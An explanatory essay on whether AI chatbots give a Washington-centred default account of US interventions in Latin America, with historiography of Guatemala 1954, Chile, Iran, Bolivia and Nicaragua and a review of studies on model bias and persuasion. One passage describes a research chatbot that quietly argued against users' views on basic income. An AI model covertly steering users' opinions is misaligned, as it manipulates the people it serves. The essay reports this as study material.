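# Whose account of contested foreign interventions language models give by default

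## What would it mean for a model to give Washington's account?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about history, including coups, invasions and covert operations in which one country tried to change another's government. Governments, victims and historians describe such events differently, so an answer has to follow one description or combine several. One suspicion is that the answers follow Washington's account, especially of US-backed interventions in Latin America.

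A model's default account of an event is the answer it gives to a plain question that names no viewpoint. An account is Washington-centric if it relies on the US government's categories, motives, sources and range of debate, whether or not it is favourable to that government.

The fall of Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, in June 1954 is a good test case for these terms. The three versions below are constructed for illustration, though the Washington version and the supporters' version borrow from broadcasts of that week.

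As Washington put it at the time:

> International communism, directed from Moscow, picked Guatemala as its base in the Americas and took over the country's unions, press and land reform. In June 1954 patriotic Guatemalans under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas rose against the regime. President Árbenz resigned, and Guatemala is free again.

As the overthrown government's supporters tell it:

> In June 1954 the United States made war on Guatemala for a banana company. Our elected president, Árbenz, was giving land to peasants, including some of the United Fruit Company's. Washington shouted communism, hired mercenaries, bombed our towns and ended ten years of democracy.

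As a careful historian might:

In June 1954 a CIA operation forced out Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. The agency trained and paid a small exile force under Carlos Castillo Armas and ran a propaganda campaign. Guatemalan officers then abandoned Árbenz. He had ties to the country's Communists, who were few but well placed. Historians still disagree about how much Washington acted out of fear of communism and how much to protect United Fruit's interests.

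### Six places where a viewpoint enters

The first consideration is the label, because "coup", "intervention" and "liberation" can all refer to the same ten days. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles spoke of "peace and freedom" returning to a sister republic, while Árbenz spoke of "a cruel war against Guatemala" in his resignation speech, reprinted in *Jacobo Árbenz's Resignation Speech, 1954* (Dunn and Willoughby, 2026). Compromise labels reflect a viewpoint too. The CIA's chief historian later wrote that the operation "supported the 1954 coup d'état", acknowledging the coup but implying that someone else carried it out.

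A model can give Washington's account through its choice of grammatical agent, the one who does things in the sentence. Dulles told his audience, "The situation is being cured by the Guatemalans themselves." Milestone Documents' *Radio and Television Address on Communism in Guatemala* contrasts this line with his own part in organising the coup. In Árbenz's speech, the agents are the United Fruit Company and "US ruling circles". A careful account needs two subjects, because the CIA ran the operation and Guatemalan officers decided how it ended.

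A model can also give Washington's account through the order in which it presents causes. Dulles (1954), in *Radio and Television Address on Communism in Guatemala*, opened with "the evil purpose of the Kremlin" and mentioned United Fruit only near the end, where he called the dispute "relatively unimportant". Árbenz argued that communism was the pretext and the company's money the reason. Cullather (1999), in *Secret History*, which he wrote as an internal CIA history of the operation, starts his background with Guatemala's coffee economy and the revolution of 1944. He remarks that CIA officers saw the country's politics "as part of a global pattern of Communist activity". A chatbot answer can be entirely accurate and still make the same choice as those officers if its opening sentence places Guatemala in the Cold War.

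An outside reader will find it harder to tell whose sources the account relies on. Cullather had over 180,000 pages of agency records, but he warned that they could show only how CIA analysts perceived Guatemalan leaders, not what those leaders intended. Dunn and Willoughby take their English text of Árbenz's farewell from the CIA's online reading room, so students get even the president's own words through the agency that deposed him. While Cullather worked at the CIA, its history course assigned an article on the Guatemalan operation that he later learned was based on disinformation the agency itself had spread in 1954. If the CIA could mislead its own trainees this way, a language model can certainly pick up the same material from whatever text its developers collect.

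Omission may mislead more than any false statement. Dulles's address never mentions a US role in the change of government, as the College of Wooster notes in its commentary on the transcript. The supporters' version, in turn, leaves out Árbenz's Communist ties, which the historian Piero Gleijeses brought to light. The clearest example is a volume of diplomatic documents covering Guatemala in these years, which the State Department published in 1983. The compiler had included references to the covert operation, but declassification reviewers refused to release them, and the department printed the rest without warning readers. The documents in the volume were genuine, but the department's chief historian conceded in 2003, in the preface to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1952–1954, Guatemala*, that the result had been "an incomplete and distorted history". Leaving out or softening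 the damaging core facts of an event without stating anything false is called sanitization.

The moral verdict is the most visible of the six, so readers can easily mistake it for the whole viewpoint. Suppose a chatbot answers that the Guatemalan operation was a shameful blunder that stained America's reputation and gave the CIA the false confidence that led to its failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. That answer condemns US policy but is still entirely Washington-centric. In it, the United States is the only party that acts and the only one harmed, and the question it addresses, whether covert action worked, is one that officials in Washington were debating among themselves.

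Cullather's study shows how easily a critical account can still centre on Washington. He wrote that the CIA's operation in Guatemala replaced "a popular, elected government with a political nonentity". But he was writing for CIA officers and trainees, organised the study around how the agency defines success, and described the result as a "cautionary tale for future covert operators". He saw the risk and gave Guatemalan politics a good deal of room. In his introduction he also complains of rumours he had met in the Philippines, a "surrogate history in which the CIA is the only real actor". Such stories are hostile to Washington, but they also give the country's own people no part in events.

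### How a model comes to have a default account

Training shapes a model's output in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous collection of text and adjusts its internal settings after each error. Phrases and storylines that are common in the collection become likely in its output. After pretraining, the model has no settled account of Guatemala. Given the first lines of an embassy cable or a union pamphlet, it will continue that document.

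The contents of the collection therefore matter, and Latin America supplies little of it. Spanish and Portuguese make up only 2 to 3% of the training material for existing models, according to Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*. But a text's language doesn't determine its viewpoint, and some of the harshest books on the Guatemalan coup appeared in English from American publishers.

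The developer then post-trains the model on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, until the text predictor behaves like an assistant. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*, an explainer written with climate change in mind, says this stage "tends to collapse many plausible replies into one good, safe, helpful reply". The model still retains traces of the cable and the pamphlet, but it now answers a plain question with a single account, which is its default.

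When web search is switched on, the system gives the model extracts from web pages along with the user's question, which also pulls the answer towards whatever those pages support. The same model can therefore give one account of Guatemala from memory and another after a search.

### Four hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that models side with Washington. This view is close to official policy in Chile, which launched a regional model called Latam-GPT in February 2026. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) reports that the science minister, Aldo Valle, presented it as an answer to prejudices about the region's people. Rivero quotes Álvaro Soto, who directs the centre that built it, as saying that if you ask one of the big models for an example "it will probably talk about George Washington". *Location Not Found* (2026) offers better evidence. It finds that models asked ordinary questions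 about places sometimes replace the local fact with the American one, sometimes add the American one for no reason, and sometimes pick the American reading of an ambiguous question. Answers that openly compared the local case with the United States made up only 1.4% on average, so the slant is usually an unstated assumption. Questions about government and infrastructure were among the worst affected. But all these questions concerned everyday facts, so the results may not carry over to coups. If the hypothesis does hold for coups, a model asked a plain question about Guatemala should mention the Cold War in its first sentence and treat Guatemalans as bystanders.

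Critics of "woke" AI expect the reverse. They argue that journalists, academics and technology workers lean left, write much of the text that models learn from, and set the standards for rating answers. They therefore expect models to describe US foreign policy as a list of imperial crimes and say little about what Washington's opponents did. On Guatemala, a model would lead with United Fruit and omit the Communists. The closest evidence concerns domestic events. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o by default gave a liberal framing to a wide range of events in American history, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. It is doubtful that this carries over to foreign policy, because "liberal" here means liberal within American politics, and alarm about Guatemala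 was growing in Washington under Truman, a Democrat, before Eisenhower's administration carried out the coup. A model could give a liberal account of strikes in Seattle and still give the State Department's account of Guatemala.

Or perhaps models just repeat mainstream scholarship. The writer Dan Williams argues that language models are a "technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts after social media had moved it away, an idea that Roper (2026) takes up with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, adds that we should expect different companies' models to agree because they all pretrain on much the same text. If this is right, a plain question about Guatemala should get an answer close to a careful historian's account. But it is unclear what "mainstream" means when experts disagree. Historians still argue about Washington's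 motives in 1954, so a model can't repeat a single consensus as it can on climate change, and has to report the argument or choose a side. This hypothesis is also compatible with the first, because scholarship that draws heavily on declassified US files can be excellent and still present events from Washington's perspective.

Finally, there may be no single default, because the answer depends on the model, the wording and the language in which the user asks. *Echoes of Power* (2025) put 50 questions on international affairs to ChatGPT and to the Chinese model DeepSeek and found that each reflected the perspective of its home country. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found near-perfect agreement across languages on Ottoman rule and on the Holocaust in Romania. Answers differed by language on questions tied to versions of the past that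 a country's government or public memory promotes. On the population history of Transylvania, answers in Hungarian differed sharply from the rest. *Same question, different history* (2026) reports a similar pattern for disputes over who invented what. It also reports wide differences between models, which it interprets as a sign that developers could change the behaviour. None of these studies tested US interventions in Latin America, but they suggest that a result from one chatbot in English should not be generalised to all AI models.

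### Whether a default account moves its readers

A model's framing would matter little in practice if readers ignored it and kept only the facts. Shu, Karell, Keitaro Okura and Thomas Davidson tested whether readers do this with 1,912 participants sampled to resemble the US population. The experiment covered the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Both events belong to American domestic history, so the experiment did not test accounts of foreign interventions.

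Each participant read about both events in one of four versions, assigned at random: text from Wikipedia, a default GPT-4o summary, or a GPT-4o summary that the researchers steered in a liberal or conservative direction. For the default summaries, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. All the summaries were accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

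| Version read | Average opinion (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Conservative GPT-4o summary | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| Default GPT-4o summary | 3.57 |
| Liberal GPT-4o summary | 3.67 |

The default summary moved opinion by a tenth of a point compared with Wikipedia, about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. The standardised effect was 0.14, which is small. It was statistically significant for the whole sample, but Shu and colleagues could not detect it when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline. The experiment measured the gap between two sources people actually use, and it does not show which was closer to the historians.

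Neither the accuracy of the summaries nor what readers learned from them protected readers from the slant. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) report in *Generating the Past*, a companion paper using the same participants, that people who read the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia, even when the summaries were slanted. This may simply be because the summaries were easier to read.

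The team deliberately chose obscure events. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that famous events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect, because people have already made up their minds about them. By that reasoning, a summary of the 1954 coup should influence a reader in Ohio more than one in Guatemala City, but the experiment didn't test this.

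Karell thought small shifts might add up over months of use, but a later field experiment gives some reason to doubt it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, and the weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations.

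However, much of the weakness arose because 40% of the people with the slanted chatbot never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Someone who asks about a coup has already raised the subject. In a side test closer to that situation, the same project's researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced picture of it. The favourable picture moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

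## What do historians agree on, and where do they still divide?

Accurate summaries can still shift opinion, as Shu and colleagues found, so to judge a model's answer about an event, a reader needs to know what historians agree on and what they dispute, as well as whether the facts are right. For example, it is wrong to call the CIA's role in Guatemala "alleged", because the agency's own files confirm it, while calling the Chilean coup of 1973 a CIA operation goes well beyond the evidence.

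### Guatemala, 1954

No serious historian now disputes that the CIA planned, financed and armed the operation against Árbenz. The conflict sharpened in 1952 with Decree 900, a land reform law that gave peasants the use of land taken from big owners, the biggest of which was United Fruit. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), the government offered the company $600,000, based on the low land values United Fruit had itself declared to save tax. The Truman administration backed a first plot, codenamed PBFORTUNE, in 1952, but it failed. Eisenhower's administration approved PBSUCCESS in 1953, and Árbenz resigned on 27 June 1954.

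The CIA didn't win in the way it had planned. Shaffer, in *The 1954 Coup in Guatemala and the Teaching of U.S. Foreign Relations*, highlights three points from Cullather's history: the exiles' invasion went badly, the propaganda campaign failed to bring the government down, and the army's change of sides saved the operation. The agency showed surprisingly little interest in why the army had turned. Its officers preferred the legend that Árbenz "lost his nerve" under air attacks and radio propaganda, as Cullather put it in a passage the College of Wooster reproduces. A chatbot answer that credits brilliant CIA radio work repeats this legend. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), better explains the army's change of sides: Guatemalan officers expected US troops to follow if the army beat the exiles. On this reading, American power decided the outcome, but largely through a threat Washington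 never had to carry out.

The older argument is over Washington's motive. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), held that the main aim was to protect United Fruit's investments. They could point to the company's lobbying and connections. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal, Secretary of State Dulles and his brother Allen, the head of the CIA, both owned stock in the company, but there is no proof that it helped organise or execute the coup. Richard Immerman's *The CIA in Guatemala*, also from 1982, put more weight on the Cold War outlook of US officials. Murillo Jiménez reviewed the two books together for Costa Rican readers in *La intervención norteamericana en Guatemala en 1954* (1985), noting that most of the literature was already critical of US policy.

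Cullather sided with the security explanation after reading the CIA's files. He thought officials had badly misread Guatemala but that their fear was real. The US Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against United Fruit within days of Árbenz's resignation, which supports his view because the suit would be surprising if the US had overthrown the government for the company's sake. Still, he set out the evidence for the company's influence so fairly that Shaffer's students used his book to argue both sides. The two motives are hard to separate, since United Fruit spent years telling Americans that land reform was communism and may have caused some of the fear. Gleijeses, whom Kirkland quotes in a study of US military attachés in Guatemala, refused to name one "convenient villain" and wrote of "a complex interplay of imperial hubris, security concerns, and economic interests".

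Historians also differ on how close Árbenz was to the Communists. In Shaffer's summary, Cullather saw Árbenz as a democrat who took ideas from Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and had no substantive ties to Moscow when the CIA began to work against him. Gleijeses interviewed Árbenz's widow and the Communist leader José Manuel Fortuny, and concluded that Árbenz had privately come to share the party's beliefs. Both historians agree that the Soviet Union was not running Guatemala. Cullather also wrote that official decrees and "unofficial goon squads" had all but ended free speech and assembly in the government's last months, though he saw the repression as a reaction to real subversion that the CIA had organised.

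More recent work considers a wider range of actors. Jim Handy, a historian of rural Guatemala, attributes the coup mostly to internal causes, according to Kirkland. Moulton's *Caribbean Blood Pacts* (2026) adds Guatemalan reactionaries, neighbouring dictators and the British government to the CIA and United Fruit, and argues that these forces launched their own plots while asking Washington to step in. *New Latin American Cold War Historiography*, an essay by Vargas Llosa, a master's student, follows Moulton's earlier articles on the dictators Somoza of Nicaragua, Trujillo of the Dominican Republic and Carías of Honduras, who funded anti-communist exiles in the 1940s and denied it to US officials. PBFORTUNE began after Somoza approached the Truman administration, and in Moulton's view it failed because the Americans did not understand the network they had joined. About six months after the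 coup, despite opposition from US officials, members of that network helped rebels invade Costa Rica with guns the CIA had supplied for Guatemala.

### Chile, 1970 to 1973

Chile had a failed coup in 1970 and a successful one in 1973, and careless accounts merge them. The evidence that the CIA promoted the 1970 attempt is overwhelming. Historians still disagree about what the documents on the 1973 coup show as a whole, even though they agree about nearly every individual document.

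The CIA had worked against the socialist Salvador Allende for years. In a report to Congress, the CIA (2000) acknowledged that a White House committee approved $3 million to keep him from winning the 1964 election. When he came first in September 1970 with 36.3% of the vote, Chile's Congress still had to confirm the result, and President Nixon told the CIA to stop him. Track I was a political campaign to persuade Chile's legislators to choose someone else, and Track II was a search for officers willing to carry out a coup.

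General René Schneider, the army's commander, was an obstacle to a coup because he insisted on following the constitution. The plotters wanted to kidnap him, and the CIA agreed that any coup would require it. On 22 October 1970 a group under a retired general, Roberto Viaux, shot Schneider in a botched kidnapping, and he died of his wounds. According to the CIA, Viaux was acting on his own by then, since the agency had withdrawn its support four days earlier, and nobody intended a killing. The agency had given three submachine guns to a second group, which returned them unused. It later passed $35,000 to the Viaux group, partly "for humanitarian reasons". Kornbluh (2014), in *Showdown in Santiago*, treats the payment as money to help assassins flee and keep quiet. He also quotes a cable, sent the day after the shooting, in which headquarters praised its Santiago station for an "excellent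 job" of guiding the Chileans towards a military solution. The cable is hard to reconcile with the CIA having abandoned the plot, though it does not prove an intention to kill.

Once Allende was in office, the CIA funded opposition parties and the newspaper *El Mercurio*. A Senate committee under Frank Church put covert spending between 1970 and the 1973 coup at $8 million, while the CIA's own figure is about $6.5 million. The Nixon administration also cut export credits and obstructed loans from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, as Kornbluh told NPR's *The U.S. set the stage for a coup in Chile*. Answers should be careful about whether the CIA paid the truckers whose strikes emptied the shops. The political scientist Peter Siavelis told NPR that it did. The Senate committee found a less direct link, which was that some private groups receiving CIA money had supported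 strikers.

The armed forces attacked the presidential palace on 11 September 1973. Allende killed himself inside, and General Augusto Pinochet began a dictatorship that lasted 17 years, during which more than 3,000 people died or disappeared and about 38,000 became political prisoners. The Church Committee found no evidence that the United States was "directly involved, covertly" in the coup, but thought the United States had probably given the impression that it "would not look with disfavor" on a coup. The CIA's report, a quarter of a century later, reached much the same conclusion. According to that report, a Chilean officer asked for American help the day before, and an agency officer refused, calling the coup an internal matter.

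Kornbluh runs the Chile project at the National Security Archive, a private research group that obtains and publishes secret government documents. Even he, one of Washington's harshest critics, accepts that the United States did not take part directly in the coup. He calls the question a "red herring", since American officials had concluded in October 1972 that the Chilean military would not need their help. He thinks the important question is whether Nixon's government tried to create the conditions for a coup. He cites notes for a November 1970 meeting by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, which proposed conditions in which "a collapse or overthrow might be feasible". Kissinger told Nixon five days after the coup, "We didn't do it. I mean we ..."

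Jack Devine, who handled the *El Mercurio* money as a young CIA officer in Santiago, answered Kornbluh in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He conceded that the agency's activities had contributed to Allende's fall, but said that the aim was to keep the opposition alive until the 1976 elections and that the effect was small compared with that of a collapsing economy and a polarised country. He replied to Kissinger's words by saying that politicians often take credit for events they like. That is a fair point, and it also applies to the CIA. Kornbluh's best evidence for the importance of *El Mercurio* is an agency memo whose writers had a programme to defend when they claimed that the project "played a significant role in setting the stage" for the coup. The remaining disagreement is over what would have happened without US pressure, and newly released cables are unlikely to resolve it.

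Kristian Gustafson's book *Hostile Intent* (2007) claimed the middle ground between those who blame the United States for everything and those who blame it for nothing. Three reviews share the book's title. Robarge (2007), writing in the CIA's own journal, welcomed it as "the indispensable study", and American Diplomacy's review (2008) agreed that the American-engineered coup belonged to "popular mythology". Weeks was less impressed, because historians of Chile had rejected total American responsibility long before. He cited Frederick Nunn in 1976 as well as Kornbluh, whom Gustafson attacks. Gustafson's less familiar argument was that Washington should have intervened earlier and more competently to prevent Allende's election. That argument concerns how to run covert action, and it gives Chileans about as small a role as the CIA's planners did. History News Network's *Allende, the Third World,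 and Neoliberal Imperialism* lists Gustafson among Nixon's accusers, despite his claim to the middle ground.

The total-blame account Gustafson describes did appear in print. The Harvard Crimson's *Coverup in the Senate* (1975) said the United States was, from start to finish, "the driving force behind the destruction of Chilean democracy" and dismissed the Church Committee's report as a travesty.

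Such accounts leave out Chile's neighbours. Harmer, in *Allende's Chile and the Inter-American Cold War*, argues that the contest between Cuba, Chile, the United States and Brazil shaped events more than any conflict between Washington and Moscow. Brazil's military rulers wanted Allende gone for their own reasons. According to Vargas Llosa's essay, the plotters sent a retired admiral to Brasília in August 1973 because they worried that Peru might attack during a coup, and Brazilian officers assured him that it would not. But Brazil was not acting independently of Washington. The National Security Archive's *Brazil Conspired with U.S. to Overthrow Allende* (2009) presents records of Nixon and Brazil's president, Emílio Médici, discussing joint action against Allende.

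The junta also published its own official falsification, the "White Book", which justified the coup with "Plan Z", a supposed left-wing scheme to murder military commanders. The CIA judged at the time that Plan Z was probably disinformation, although Chileans who had worked with the agency helped write the book. A model that presents Plan Z as a real threat is repeating the junta's propaganda.

### Iran, 1953

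Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, nationalised the British-owned oil industry in 1951. The CIA and Britain's MI6 plotted to remove him and persuaded the shah to sign a decree dismissing him. The plan failed on the night of 15 August 1953, when Mosaddegh's guards arrested the officer who delivered the decree, and the shah fled the country. Four days later, crowds and army units overthrew Mosaddegh.

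Historians disagree about those four days. The political scientist Mark Gasiorowski interviewed retired CIA officers for a 1987 article and concluded that the agency's team in Tehran had rescued the plot by sheltering the shah's choice of prime minister, publicising the decree and paying for crowds. Ervand Abrahamian, in *The Coup* (2013), also holds the CIA and MI6 responsible, but he thinks they acted to keep control of oil, while Gasiorowski stresses fear of communism. The former Iranian diplomat Darioush Bayandor argues instead, in *Iran and the CIA* (2010), that the foreign plot was over by 16 August and that clerics and royalist Iranians brought Mosaddegh down. Ray Takeyh made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2014.

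The State Department published a volume of documents on the operation in 2017. Its 1989 volume on the same years had left out the CIA. The 2017 volume includes detailed plans for a coup, but also a cable of 18 August in which CIA headquarters, believing the attempt had failed, told its Tehran station to stop unless the people on the spot strongly disagreed. Bayandor's supporters can cite that cable, but it only shows what Washington thought, and the dispute is about what a handful of people did in Tehran. The CIA destroyed many of its original files on the operation in the early 1960s. An internal agency history, partly released in 2013, describes the coup as "carried out under CIA direction as an act of U.S. foreign policy". A defender of Bayandor might say that this sentence isn't decisive, since intelligence agencies like to claim successes.

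### Bolivia, 2019

Whether Evo Morales's fall in Bolivia was a coup is disputed. Morales, president since 2006, ran for a fourth term in October 2019, although voters had refused in a 2016 referendum to lift the limit on terms. He needed a lead of ten percentage points to avoid a second round. Officials stopped publishing the quick count when his lead was just under eight points, and when they resumed a day later it was slightly above ten. Protests spread, police mutinied, and on 10 November the head of the armed forces publicly suggested that Morales resign, which he did that day. Jeanine Áñez, an opposition senator, took over in a legislative session without a quorum, after the officials ahead of her in the line of succession had resigned.

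People who call this a coup emphasise the general's intervention and the missing quorum, while those who reject the term emphasise the mass protests, Morales's disregard of the referendum and the constitutional court's acceptance of Áñez. Security forces killed protesters at Sacaba and Senkata that November. An international panel of experts later called both events massacres, a finding that does not depend on whether there was a coup. Morales's party won the next election, in 2020.

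The day after Bolivia's 2019 election, the Organization of American States, which monitored the vote, questioned the late shift towards Morales, and on 10 November its auditors reported "clear manipulations". Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez then reanalysed the count. They found that late votes could have favoured Morales without any fraud, and traced the apparent jump in the organisation's statistics to methodological errors. The economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover, using a different comparison, did find signs of fraud. The audit also reported hidden computer servers and tally sheets with suspect signatures, which the statistical criticism doesn't address. It is therefore too strong to say either that researchers debunked the audit or that it proved Morales stole the election. The Trump administration welcomed Morales's departure, but no released document shows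 that the administration organised it.

### Three schools of thought

Historians' disagreements over individual events follow broader disagreements about Latin America's Cold War. Realist historians, also called the strategic school, explain US interventions as moves in a rivalry between states. In their view, US officials acted because they feared, rightly or wrongly, Soviet influence near their borders. The New Left school sees US power and economic interest as the main causes. Its founding text, William Appleman Williams's *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy* (1959), argued that the American wish to spread liberalism and capitalism abroad had often harmed the people there.

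Both schools worked mainly from US sources and asked mainly about US motives, so a New Left history can condemn Washington and still center on it. The historian Gilbert Joseph, quoted in *Rethinking Latin America's Cold War* (Booth, 2020), complained that the two schools shared a "veritable obsession with first causes, with blame."

Simple versions of either school have trouble explaining Bolivia in the 1950s. Its revolutionary government of 1952 nationalised tin mines, redistributed land and had Marxist support, yet the Eisenhower administration sent it aid while plotting against Árbenz in Guatemala. Kenneth Lehman's explanation, as Vargas Llosa reports it, is that officials blamed Bolivian radicalism on economic collapse and Guatemalan radicalism on hostility to the United States. A New Left historian could reply that US investors had far less at stake in Bolivian tin than United Fruit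 had in Guatemala. But a historian who argues this already accepts that the particular country matters, which is the starting point of the newer research.

Since the 1990s, historians have worked in Latin American archives and shown that local actors had their own aims. Booth describes six layers of conflict in the region, from the oldest, between landowners and peasants, through disputes over labour and national sovereignty, to the rivalry between the US and Soviet blocs. Most of these began long before the Cold War. This undermines the pro-US account of a hemisphere defended against Moscow, because much of what Washington took for Soviet advance was a fight over land or wages. It also undermines the account that attributes everything to Washington, because Somoza and the Chilean officers took an active part and made their own decisions. The historian Max Paul Friedman has argued that local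 elites could shape conflicts more than their American patrons wanted.

Overcorrecting is also a danger, and historians have argued about this too. Hal Brands's *Latin America's Cold War* (2010), based on archives in thirteen countries, found "substantial symmetry" between outside support for the left and for the right, and described a cycle in which each side's extremism fed the other's. Walcher, Gilderhus and colleagues (2011), in *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*, admired the research, but several rejected the claim of symmetry. Alan McPherson attributed 90 percent of the violence to conservative military states.

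Field (2023), in *Agency, Empire, and the United States in Cold War Latin America*, finds historians still divided over whether to move the United States out of the centre of the region's Cold War history. Most specialists on the region favour doing so, but Stephen Rabe and Greg Grandin still write about an American empire, and Daniel Bessner and Fredrik Logevall have called for returning the United States to the centre. Field notes that even books that avoid the word "empire" tend to describe people navigating a US-led hierarchy. Booth accepts that Pinochet was not a US puppet but asks whether this matters "when both sides shared the same enemies". A model's answer that names Chilean plotters should therefore still describe what the United States did.

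### What the sources leave out

The American record is large but incomplete. The Clinton administration released about 24,000 documents on Chile, but Axios' *US declassifies historic Nixon intelligence reports on 1973 Chile coup* (2023) reported that some of Nixon's daily intelligence briefs on the coup came out only fifty years later. On Guatemala, the CIA published Cullather's history in 1997 with less than 1 percent of the documents behind it. One sentence in the published text lists Vietnam, Iran and a blanked-out entry as countries where US officials learned that intervention produces corrupt allies. Censors also removed five pages of biographical data about people in Guatemala from an appendix on assassination planning. There is no evidence that the CIA had anyone on its lists killed, but readers still can't see who was on them.

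Even the Church Committee, often the best source on Chile, saw only part of the record. National Security Archive (2025) describes how President Ford's White House withheld notes of the November 1970 meeting at which Nixon spoke of bringing Allende down. Kissinger concealed the transcripts of his telephone calls, and the CIA withheld records of the $35,000. The committee based its finding of no direct involvement on the papers it had. Later releases have made American intentions look worse but have not overturned that finding. The committee also wrote studies of Congo, Indonesia, Laos and one other country, which remain secret.

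Other governments have released far fewer records than the United States. Cuba's archives are closed to most researchers, MI6 does not release its files on Iran, and Chile's armed forces have disclosed little about their own plotting. Historians therefore depend on what American officials noticed and chose to record, a limit Cullather met in the CIA's files. But these records also expose American misconduct in more detail than Cuban or Brazilian misconduct. Kornbluh told NPR that the United States was "caught red-handed" in Chile, and this is partly because it kept the paperwork and later released some of it. NPR cites estimates that Allende's 1970 campaign received $350,000 from Cuba and at least $400,000 from Moscow, but the evidence comes from the CIA and a book on the KGB, and far fewer files are available to support it.

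New archives can change historians' accounts. The National Security Archive reports that the investigative reporter Roberto Simon used Brazilian, Chilean and US records to show that Brazil's dictatorship worked against Allende and then helped the junta consolidate its power. A model that learned mostly from older English-language books would tend to leave Brazil out, even if those books were not slanted towards Washington.

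Truth commissions fill a different gap by collecting testimony from victims who appear in diplomatic cables only as numbers, if at all. Guatemala's commission reported in 1999 that the civil war of 1960 to 1996 had left more than 200,000 people dead or disappeared, and attributed 93 percent of the violations it documented to state forces and allied paramilitaries. Commissions investigate only what their mandates cover. Chile's commission of 1991 examined abuses from 11 September 1973 onwards, so its silence about earlier US pressure on Allende is not evidence for or against such pressure.

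Courts address even narrower questions. In the 1980s the Reagan administration armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. The International Court of Justice ruled in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that this support, along with the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, had broken international law. It rejected the American defence that Washington was protecting El Salvador, whose rebels had received arms through Nicaragua. The judges thought some arms had passed that way up to early 1981, but they could not attribute the traffic to the Nicaraguan government. They also declined to hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did, because they had no proof that it controlled the individual operations. The United States had withdrawn before the court considered the merits, so the judges never heard its full case. The American judge,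 Stephen Schwebel, dissented and accused Nicaragua of misleading the court about the arms. The ruling settles only what the court held to be unlawful, so historians must still judge how far the contras were Washington's creation and how far they grew out of Nicaraguan grievances.

The table sets out the points against which a plain answer about each case can be checked.

| Case | Settled | Disputed |
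|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1954 | The CIA planned, paid for and armed the operation. The army abandoned Árbenz. Moscow did not run his government. | The weight of United Fruit against fear of communism; Árbenz's own beliefs; how far regional dictators drove events |
| Chile, 1970 | Nixon ordered the CIA to stop Allende. The CIA sought a coup and backed plans to kidnap Schneider. | The CIA's responsibility for the attack that killed Schneider |
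| Chile, 1973 | The United States funded the opposition and applied economic pressure. Chilean officers carried out the coup. There is no evidence of direct US participation. | Whether US policy aimed at a coup; whether one would have come anyway; the weight of Brazil's part |
| Iran, 1953 | The CIA and MI6 plotted to remove Mosaddegh, and their first attempt failed. | Who brought about his fall on 19 August; oil against fear of communism as the motive |
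| Nicaragua, 1980s | The United States armed and financed the contras and mined harbours. The court ruled this unlawful. | US control over contra conduct; the scale of Sandinista arms supplies to El Salvador; the contras' local roots |
| Bolivia, 2019 | Morales resigned after protests, a police mutiny and the army chief's public suggestion. Security forces killed protesters under Áñez. | Whether to call it a coup; whether fraud affected the result; any US role behind the scenes |

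## What do models say about coups and interventions in Latin America?

Published tests of chatbots on Latin American interventions are few and small. When people asked directly what the United States had done, the chatbots usually gave fairly detailed, mostly accurate answers. But when a Chilean student simply asked three of them what happened in Chile in 1973, all three left the United States out.

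### A first trial of ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, John Perry asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to list US interventions in Latin America since 1950. Perry, who lives in Nicaragua, wrote about the answers in *Should we be concerned about what ChatGPT “thinks” about Latin America?*, an article for the Council on Hemispheric Affairs (COHA), a think tank that has long criticised US policy. ChatGPT listed twelve interventions. In its account, the CIA orchestrated the Guatemalan coup of 1954, and the United States supported the coups in Chile in 1973 and Honduras in 2009, as well as a failed one in Venezuela in 2002.

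The list describes covert operations as a critic of US policy might, but it presents Washington's stated reasons for open invasions as fact. The entry on Guatemala names the CIA and United Fruit and omits the Communists, as critics of "woke" AI would expect. But in the list, US troops entered the Dominican Republic in 1965 "to prevent a communist takeover" and Haiti in 1994 "to restore democracy". The entry on Panama mentions the drug charges against Manuel Noriega but not his years on the CIA's payroll. The list omits the Brazilian coup of 1964, although the United States encouraged it and sent warships in case the plotters needed help. Perry guessed that ChatGPT's answers lean left or right according to the amount and slant of the online material on each subject. That could explain the list, but he didn't test it.

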